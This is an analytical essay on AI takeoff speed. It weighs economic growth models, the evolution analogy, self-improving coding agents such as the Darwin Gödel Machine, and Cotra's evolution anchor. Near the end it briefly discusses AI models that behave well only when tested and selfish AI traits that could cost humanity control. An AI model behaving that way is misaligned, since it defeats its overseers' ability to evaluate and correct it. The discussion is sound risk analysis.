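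These figures look more precise than they are. When Hanson simply added exponentials together, he needed an extra one with a doubling time of 58 years to cover the period from 1730 to 1903. If that counts as a mode, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. His forecast also changed between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list message, gave a doubling time of one month to four years, while Hanson (2000), a later revision of the paper, gave one of days.

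Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth in the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The blended model, which he preferred and which produces the two-week forecast, predicted only 22-fold. More recently, it has overestimated growth. Its formula implies that output would double in about 13 years early in this century, but according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

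### Kremer, Roodman and the hyperbola

Other researchers describe the same history with a single curve that keeps getting steeper. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates since the birth of Jesus. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

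The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a mechanism in 1993. More people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, who produce still more ideas. He concluded that the population growth rate had risen in proportion to population. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a more general rule:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is world output or population, and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. Any *B* above 0 leads to a singularity, because the equation is the power law for self-improvement with *p* equal to 1 + *B*. Kremer found a *B* of about 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Roodman estimated a *B* of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before.

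Standard growth models avoid a singularity by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman showed that growth in these models tends to explode if investment also improves technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

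Roodman also added random shocks to his model, which produced a range of possible histories. Half of the simulated paths starting from the 2019 economy reached infinite output by 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy is unstable rather than as a literal forecast. When he let growth use up natural resources in a related simulation, output exploded and then collapsed.

Roodman's model fits the past two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher each time than in at least 90 per cent of the paths the model generated from earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break from earlier growth. Output since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts, and recent growth has also been too slow to fit Hanson's blended modes.

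Hanson found that a hyperbola fitted his data much worse than his model of growth modes, with an average error of 10 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three, so his model should fit better even if it is no closer to the truth.

### The early data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that most of the early data are too poor to support a hyperbola. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found little sign of hyperbolic growth in archaeological estimates. When he fitted the growth rule to population figures up to 1700, *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth, but he gave this result little weight because he did not trust the figures. He concluded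 that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola.

Christiano agreed in the comments that the early figures might be useless for this purpose. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before AD 1. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. An error in one ancient population figure could therefore remove the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

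Christiano still saw no reason to prefer sudden steps. Garfinkel had listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy sources, transport speed, education levels and use of organised research. Christiano replied that if many separate causes affect growth, their combined effect should be gradual unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought that one change might have set off the next, but admitted that historians' accounts of this process were never fully satisfying.

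In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above 0 leads to a singularity. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in steps, but pointed out that steps can also lead to a singularity. If each of Hanson's growth modes lasts about eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the last, the next mode would last about four months and the one after it less than a day. Hanson doubted that the series could continue for long, because the economy would soon reach physical limits.

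Christiano concluded that history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will soon speed up again. That is still enough to cast doubt on the common assumption that growth in this century will resemble growth in the last.

### Hyperbolic growth with a slow takeoff

Christiano thinks growth will most likely accelerate further, roughly along a hyperbola, yet he also expects a slow takeoff. Under his 2018 definition, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. To double in four years, output must grow 19 per cent a year, about five times the average rate between 2000 and 2019.

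The next table applies the growth rule to three values of *B*, starting with a doubling that takes 16 years.

| Doubling of world output | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 | *B* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| 2nd | 11 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| 3rd | 7.5 years | 4 years | 3 months |
| 4th | 5.1 years | 2 years | 11 days |
| 5th | 3.5 years | 1 year | 1.4 days |

Takeoff is slow if *B* is below 2 and fast if it is above 2. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55 or Kremer's 1, output doubles within four years well before it first doubles within one, even though the curve still leads to a singularity. With a *B* of 3, output grows by 65 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

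Hanson models economic history as a series of growth modes. Growth is exponential within each mode, but the transition to the next one would be abrupt enough to make the takeoff fast. In the example he worked out, where output ends up doubling every 2.3 weeks, it would grow by at most about half in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. He therefore predicts a faster takeoff than Christiano does, without assuming hyperbolic growth.

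The definition measures the economy, not the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that a takeoff could count as fast even if AI improved gradually, because AI might have little effect on output until it was almost good enough to transform the economy.

A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human workers. Suppose human output stays near 1 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total nearly doubled. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling, making this a slow takeoff.

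If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by about an eighth in the previous four years, plus any growth in human output. The takeoff would be fast even though AI output grew at a constant percentage rate. Accepting or rejecting the exponential premise therefore doesn't determine whether someone should expect a fast or slow takeoff.

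### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson defends his use of history as an "outside view", a prediction based on the record of similar cases that ignores what seems special about the new one. Psychologists have found that this often works. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's finish date than from a detailed plan. Hanson adds that it's too easy to invent new theories about a distant future, so people should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar problems.

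Yudkowsky responds with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. While the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve later accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and employers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Lucas argued that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists need to model the causes of people's behaviour, such as their preferences and the technology available to them.

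Yudkowsky compares Moore's law to the Phillips curve, because it records how fast human engineers improved chips. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He finds it absurd to expect such minds to take as long as human engineers to develop the next generation of chips. He once asked Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart continued the same trend after computers had become a billion times as powerful as the brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as their designers' intelligence. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

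Yudkowsky also argues that people who use the outside view get different answers because they choose different comparisons. Kurzweil compares the coming change with Moore's law, and Hanson compares it with farming and industry. One online commenter compared it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had proved true. Yudkowsky thinks the method works best when the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, as with one Christmas and the next.

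This is a good reason to doubt that the old curve will continue, but it doesn't show what the new one will look like. Yudkowsky admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and claims only that growth would be faster than Hanson predicts. The Lucas critique also counts against extending Roodman's hyperbola to 2047, since that curve describes an economy run by people.

Hanson has to show that AI belongs in the same class as farming and industry, and that his forecast doesn't depend on how he counts the growth modes. But counting one more mode changes the forecast from about two weeks to as much as four years, so he fails to meet the second condition. Yudkowsky has to produce a model that explains past growth, including the falling productivity of chip researchers, and still predicts an explosion once AI takes over the research. Economists' equations for research are an attempt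 at such a model, and whether they predict an explosion depends on the value of *r*.

Past growth may be more useful as evidence about what causes growth than as a curve to extend. In Kremer's account, growth sped up because extra output supported more people. That link broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that machines able to replace human labour might remove this limit. If companies could turn extra output into extra AI workers, the feedback loop could restart. This argument depends on AI being able to replace most human labour, including the work of finding new ideas, but not on accurate population figures for 5000 BC.

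### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs strong evidence and that its advocates haven't provided it. He also thinks that diminishing returns and bottlenecks make such growth unlikely. Economic history provides only limited support for the claim. The industrial revolution shows that growth can speed up a great deal, but the change took generations, and Garfinkel's criticism leaves little reliable evidence of a longer pattern of acceleration.

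The falling productivity of chip research supports Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns. Roodman answers that growth can still explode when ideas get harder to find, if investment in finding them rises quickly enough. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of *r* don't settle whether this would happen, because they fall on both sides of 1.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had already made a detailed argument about bottlenecks. He wrote that making electricity almost free to generate would have little immediate effect on the economy, because most of its price pays for delivery. Making some investments extremely profitable would not be enough either, because investors race to be first and start such projects before the most profitable time, which uses up most of the extra profit. To make the whole economy grow very fast, a technology would have to greatly improve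 the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding, which means raising the productivity of nearly every kind of capital.

No technology had done this by 1998, and Hanson doubted that any single one could do it quickly. AI that could do almost any job would be the best candidate so far, because nearly every project needs labour. But projects also need land, energy, raw materials and official approval, any of which could become the new bottleneck.

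The most likely bottleneck inside an AI company is computing power for experiments, and later research has not settled how much a shortage would matter. Thorstad's objection therefore still stands, though nobody has shown that this bottleneck would be severe enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

His objections are strongest against the claim that growth would keep accelerating until machines were vastly more intelligent than people. They matter less for a short burst of growth, which the initial jump in research speed could cause even if diminishing returns prevented further acceleration.

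## Natural selection as a model of AI progress

Hanson and Roodman studied growth produced by people, who are themselves a product of natural selection. Some forecasters therefore look further back, to the history of life, for evidence about AI. They use this history for several purposes, and an objection that defeats one use may not apply to another.

Some forecasters who use evolution as a model expect AI to progress in small, slow steps. Others use it to estimate how much computation AI will require. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy includes an "evolution anchor", which assumes that training a sufficiently powerful AI would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first nervous systems and modern humans. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI systems will compete with one another, so natural selection will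 shape their behaviour.

Advocates of a fast takeoff mainly attack the expectation of small, slow steps, and their case starts from how natural selection works.

### How a useful mutation spreads

Natural selection happens whenever things copy themselves, the copies differ, and the differences affect how many copies each one makes. In living things, the differences come from mutations, which are random errors in copying DNA. Most mutations do nothing or cause harm. A rare one helps its carriers have more offspring, so it becomes more common with each generation.

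Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses two standard formulas to show how slow this is. Suppose that carriers of a mutation have, on average, 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other members of a population of size *N*:

chance that the mutation spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations this takes = 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas are approximations for small advantages in large populations. Yudkowsky's example is an advantage of 3 per cent, which is large for a mutation. A mutation with that advantage still has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because it begins in a single animal that may, by chance, die young or fail to pass it on. The table assumes a population of 100,000 and, in the last column, human generations of 25 years.

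| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations to reach everyone | Time for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,303 | 58,000 years |
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 19,000 years |
| 5% | 10% | 461 | 12,000 years |

Population size has little effect on how long an advantage takes to spread. In a population of 500,000 instead of 100,000, a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to reach every member.

The wait for a successful mutation can be longer than the time it takes to spread. In a population of a million, with one error per 100 million DNA letters copied, a particular mutation appears about once in 100 generations. If each appearance has a 6 per cent chance of success, it takes about 17 appearances, or 1,700 generations, before one takes hold. It then needs another 900 generations to reach everyone.

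Designs with several parts take longer still. Suppose mutation B gives an advantage of 5 per cent, but only to animals that also have mutation A. When 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. Once every animal has A, that chance rises to one in ten. Mutations that depend on each other therefore tend to spread one after another. Yudkowsky estimates that a complex new adaptation takes several million years, and other species get no benefit from it.

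A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post the code online the same day. An AI company can install an improvement in every copy of a model at once, without waiting for improved copies to outbreed the others.

These formulas count generations, though, and generations can be short. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes get through 768 generations in 11 days. A computer that tests a new generation of programs every minute needs 13 hours. So the 600 million years of animal evolution don't imply that AI will take a long time, even if AI researchers searched as blindly as nature did. Blind search on a computer would still need an enormous number of trials, and the amount of computation it needs depends on that number.

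### Where engineering differs

Natural selection and engineering differ in several ways besides speed. These differences explain why engineers might need fewer trials, but some are less clear-cut than proponents of fast takeoff suggest.

Natural selection has no foresight. A mutation is no more likely because an animal needs it, whereas an engineer can work out why a design fails and concentrate on the faulty part. AI researchers do this when they choose a network's structure, training data and tests. They also rely heavily on trial and error, since nobody can calculate beforehand how well a new training method will work at full scale, but unlike natural selection, they can choose sensible things to try.

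Each evolutionary step also has to help the organism immediately, or at least do it little harm. Selection can't favour a part that is useless now but would become useful in a million years, while an engineer can build a part long before the others it needs. But evolution often gets round this restriction by reusing old parts for new functions. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. Companies face a looser version of this restriction, because investors give up on research that goes too long without results.

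Animals learn during their lives, but their offspring don't inherit the knowledge. Bees build hives and beavers build dams without having worked out how, and neither could learn to build what the other builds. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that brains had little cumulative effect until humans began to pass on skills through language and writing. An AI company can copy everything that a trained model has learned, but software doesn't accumulate knowledge automatically. A language model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone saves it or uses it in further training.

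For Yudkowsky, the most important difference is that genes rarely improve selection itself. He names sex, cells and DNA as exceptions. Sex lets one descendant inherit two useful mutations that arose in different animals. Without it, the mutations would have to compete. DNA separates stored information from the machinery that uses it. Yudkowsky says a good programmer would think of such improvements within ten minutes, yet their effects were so large that biologists use them to divide up the history of life.

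Some biologists, including Richard Dawkins, think evolution has also favoured body plans that are easier to modify, so Yudkowsky may underestimate how often natural selection itself has improved. Kurzweil's forecasts assumed something similar. Even so, the improvements came slowly. About 2.7 billion years passed between the first cells and sexual reproduction, according to the dates Hanson used.

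Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as a slow outer loop of births and deaths that has produced much faster inner loops, such as brains that learn. Evolution plays no part while a child learns to read. On this view, natural selection created a better way of searching for designs, even though it went on working as before. This weakens the claim that evolution never produces better optimizers and helps the case for a fast takeoff, because it shows that a search process can produce a much faster one.

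### What evolution found hard

A long evolutionary history is weak evidence that something is difficult to build, though people sometimes assume it must be. Human engineers find freely rotating wheels easy to make, but according to *Evolutions Are Stupid*, biologists know of only three times evolution has produced one. Conversely, nobody can build a butterfly-sized machine that copies itself, although self-replicating organisms of that size are common in nature.

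Different problems are hard for evolution and for engineers because their methods differ. Selection has difficulty producing parts that are useless alone, and a wheel is little use without an axle, a bearing and something to turn it. Self-replication is the one thing every organism has to do, so selection has acted on it since life began. Human intelligence might therefore be hard for evolution and fairly easy for engineers, or the reverse, and its late arrival in the history of life doesn't show which.

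This also undermines the idea that AI must pass through the intelligence levels of an insect, a mouse and a chimpanzee before reaching ours. Computers did arithmetic better than any human decades before they could recognise a cat.

Together, these differences mean that the slowness of evolution doesn't imply that AI progress will be slow. Progress could still be slow for other reasons, since engineers have difficulties of their own, including the falling productivity of research.

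### Networks that nobody designed

The comparison between a blind search and a programmer who designs each part fits most software much better than it fits modern AI, because nobody designs the parts of a neural network. Developers start with random weights and improve them by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, a computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After very many such steps, the network may be able to translate French, though no one planned how it would do so.

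Gradient descent resembles natural selection in taking small steps that each have to bring an immediate improvement, but it uses more information per step because it gets separate feedback on every weight. Selection gets little feedback, because an animal's number of offspring reflects all its genes together and a good deal of luck. Branwen imagines a business with similarly little feedback, whose managers make millions of decisions and learn only whether the business goes bankrupt.

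Gradient descent is far more efficient than random mutation, though neither works from a plan of the finished design. In a network with a billion weights, a small step in a random direction changes the error, on average, only about 1/40,000 as much as an equal step in the best direction, and half of the random steps increase the error.

This reply limits one fast-takeoff argument. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that reads and rewrites its own source code. A neural network that inspected itself would find billions of unlabeled numbers, and its human-written code would mostly describe how to train it. At least at first, such an AI would improve itself by designing better training methods and data, so it would have to wait for a training run as usual. That would take much longer than an afternoon of programming, but far less time than evolution.

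### Variation and selection inside AI development

Some AI researchers have deliberately borrowed from evolution. They keep a population of programs, select the better ones and use a language model to modify them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this work partly to Evolution through Large Models, a system that used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". Random changes to a program's text nearly always break it. Because of the language model's training on working code, many of the programs it modifies still run, and some of them work better.

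AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs through variation and selection. It gives a language model some of the best programs found so far and asks for changes. An automatic test scores each new program, and the successful ones become examples for later rounds. The method works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. The gain is tiny, but it benefits the process that generates the variations, which hardly ever happens in biology.

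*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system, which makes a change to itself and measures whether the result is better. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would be beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems, so the newer system relies on tests instead.

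The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent uses records of its test results to propose a new feature, then writes it into its own code. The new agent is first tested on ten programming tasks, and the more promising agents are tested on more. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

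After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system had improved its own editing tools and begun making several attempts at a task, with a language model choosing the best.

Two comparison runs help to explain the gains. In one, the original agent designed all the new agents, so the designer never improved. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. This small experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim about the meta level, because improving the improver made a difference. In the other run, the researchers removed the archive, so each agent had to build on the latest version. One bad change then made later progress harder. With the archive, the ancestors of the best agent included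 two that scored worse than their parents. Because the archive kept old variants available, the system could take steps that didn't help immediately, without any foresight.

The improvements carried over to another language model. The agents had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and when they ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks while the original agent solved 19 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score much less, from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

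Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best commercial agents. Self-improvement was also unusually easy here because modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that got better at coding also got better at rewriting itself, which would not be true of a skill such as writing poetry.

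Later systems have removed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by all its descendants. This matters because the best agent today may not lead to the best agents later. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further by making the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent contains one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts. Hyperagents matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot without being designed specifically for coding, and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots. Some gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, which deals with the problem of learning that disappears.

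The most informative experiment moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They were still good at producing improved agents in the new field, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes modifications, so the system had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language models and tests stayed fixed throughout, and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

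These systems show that variation and selection can be useful inside AI development, but they don't give a reason to expect slow progress. Natural selection needs so many trials because its variations are random. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes the variations, and the system more than doubled its score in 80 trials. These systems do challenge the sharp contrast between evolution and intelligent design, because they combine both.

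### The evolution anchor

Cotra's calculation turns evolution into a quantity of computing. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) reproduces the steps. Nervous systems first appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over that period had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she put at 10,000 operations per second. She also assumed that about 10^21 of these ancestors were alive at any time:

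10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Larger animals hardly affect the total. By Cotra's figures, seven billion humans perform about 7 × 10^24 operations per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans did not exist for most of the period.

The anchor assumes that AI researchers' methods will be "about as efficient as natural selection". Cotra gave it a weight of only 10 per cent, alongside others based mainly on the human brain. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, she said that her model's estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

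Even if the estimate of 10^41 operations is right, the time needed to reach it has little to do with the millions of years evolution took. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the actual rate was about 10.7-fold. Closing the gap between GPT-3 and the anchor would take 32 years at the lower rate and less than 18 at the higher one, though neither rate could last that long unless spending kept growing enormously.

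Yudkowsky criticizes the anchor in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined series of conversations with forecasters. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people only take the comparison of computation seriously because they know less about it.

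In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available hardware, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how it affects the hardware needed. Biology provides one data point, for natural selection, which built minds with no knowledge of how to do so.

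Yudkowsky also argues that the anchor is predictably too high. It estimates the computation needed to make a mind without any idea of how to design one. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the computation needed by the least demanding known method should fall. Someone in 2006 who estimated the computation needed to repeat evolution should therefore have expected the true requirement to be lower, without knowing which discovery would lower it. Yudkowsky says he rejected such an estimate at the time, although he had not foreseen the success of gradient descent.

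Events since 2020 support him on this point. Alexander reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, not counting improvements in algorithms. At that rate, a run in 2026 would use about 2 × 10^26 operations. The anchor is several hundred trillion times larger. According to Alexander, by then models had moved well past tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. If human-level AI appears at anything like this scale, the anchor will have been too high by more than ten orders of magnitude.

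But a figure that is predictably too high may still be useful as an upper bound, which is how the anchor's defenders tend to use it. A blind search of that size produced human intelligence once, so a search guided by engineers should need no more. The comparison with 20 watts doesn't weaken this argument, because 20 watts is the power needed to run an existing brain, and the anchor estimates the computation it took to find the brain's design.

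It is less certain that 10^41 is a ceiling. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the true bound may be vastly higher. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* points out that the calculation counts only brains. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment, including the food, predators and weather that made some brains more useful than others.

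The size of this error depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. The weather supercomputer mentioned in the essay performs 6 × 10^16 operations per second, which is trivial next to 10^25 for the brains. But by the essay's estimate, the video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. If simulating the surroundings of each of the 10^21 worms took as much computation as a separate game of *Minecraft*, the total would rise about 50-million-fold, to 5 × 10^48 operations.

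The ceiling could also be too low if evolution on Earth was lucky. Only a planet where intelligence has evolved contains anyone to do this calculation, so we would see the same fossils whether such planets are common or rare. If evolution produces intelligent life on one suitable planet in a billion, a search likely to succeed would have to be about a billion times as large as Earth's history suggests.

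These objections matter most to someone who expects developers to repeat evolution. Developers instead train language models on text, which contains a huge amount of information about the world that nobody had to simulate. The anchor therefore fails as an estimate of how much computing power AI will need, but a loose version of it is still a reason to think that human-level AI doesn't require unlimited computing power. Even that version doesn't support predictions of a slow takeoff, because an upper limit on the computing power needed to reach human-level AI doesn't set a minimum time for what comes afterwards.

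The anchor also contributed little to the error in Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s and now looks too late. Alexander finds that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, and that using only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, would hardly have changed the result. The main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. She had said she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

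Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no sign of one by 2026, and credits Cotra with predicting that progress would be smooth and measurable. He also credits Yudkowsky with seeing that human-level AI would probably come before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded early or because researchers found better ones.

### Selection among AI systems

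Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, living or not. Because selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, he expects the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits. If those agents were also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

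"Selfish" here describes a trait's effect and doesn't require a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. For example, an AI might help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Its users would get what they wanted, but people in general would have less control.

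AI systems meet the conditions for selection better than companies do. Branwen notes that companies vary and often fail but can't replicate themselves. A firm that opens a new division can't copy whatever made the old one successful, so the best management practices don't spread throughout the economy. AI systems are software, which can be copied exactly and without limit. New versions supply the variation, and customers and developers decide which versions spread.

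This kind of selection can be quick. Suppose one AI model starts with 1 per cent of the market, and its use relative to that of its competitors grows 50 per cent each month. It will have half the market in less than a year. A new model also doesn't have to survive a long period as a single copy, because a company can launch it with millions of users on the first day.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like domestication than natural selection in the wild. Competition for food and mates made wolves good at looking after themselves, whereas people bred dogs to be tame and obedient. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish AI, because customers want products that serve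 them. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

Domestication works when breeders can see the trait they care about. A farmer can tell whether a dog bites, but a developer may not be able to tell whether a model behaves well only when someone is testing it. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors raise a related worry about the Darwin Gödel Machine: if the tests leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make an AI's faults worse with each generation. Dog breeders made a similar mistake when they selected for flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

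The disagreement is therefore about who does the selecting and how much they can measure. It doesn't depend on whether variations are random, whether a change takes 768 generations to spread, or whether AI research has foresight. Engineers who propose better variations and copy them instantly would make selection among AI systems faster, so the arguments that show evolution is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress don't refute Hendrycks's use of it.

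## What human evolution says about sudden gains

Advocates of a fast takeoff reject natural selection as a model of AI progress, yet they often cite human evolution as evidence that AI could improve suddenly. This looks inconsistent, because if selection is too slow and blind to show how AI will develop, it isn't obvious why its results should be evidence about AI.

Proponents of a fast takeoff draw two conclusions from human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only several million years ago, in roughly the last 1 per cent of the time since nervous systems first appeared. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools. This suggests that intelligence has a threshold beyond which a modest change in design brings an enormous gain in ability. Human intelligence also seems to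 have evolved without each gain taking far longer than the one before, which suggests that improving a mind doesn't get steeply harder as the mind gets better, as Good's argument requires.

### Larger brains and better brains

Yudkowsky thinks that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must come from how their brains work, and that brain size explains little of it. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an ape's brain only had to grow fourfold to become human, our ancestors would probably have got there much sooner.

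He uses the fourfold figure against people who say that every equal gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing power. Our ancestors became far more intelligent without their brains growing a hundredfold. But a fourfold increase is two doublings, so the record rules out only steep versions of the rule. It is compatible with a mild version, in which a large gain in intelligence takes one doubling of hardware.

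Yudkowsky also infers from brain growth that better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the body could use the saved energy for its immune system. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more lighting when it becomes more efficient that they spend more on it in total.

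We can infer from this argument that returns to larger brains were good for a long time, but not how good they were. Those returns also seem to have declined. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people today have unusually large heads and were born without their mothers dying, so selection for brain size can't have been strong recently. Perhaps more thinking stopped helping people to have children, or perhaps larger brains stopped helping them to think. Only the second possibility would matter for AI, and we can't tell from skulls which is true.

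Better hardware can also make better algorithms more valuable, and vice versa. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1 per cent. It is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, an AI might become able to sustain its own improvement just because someone ran it on far more chips. He sees hardly any way to estimate how likely this is.

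### The missing slowdown

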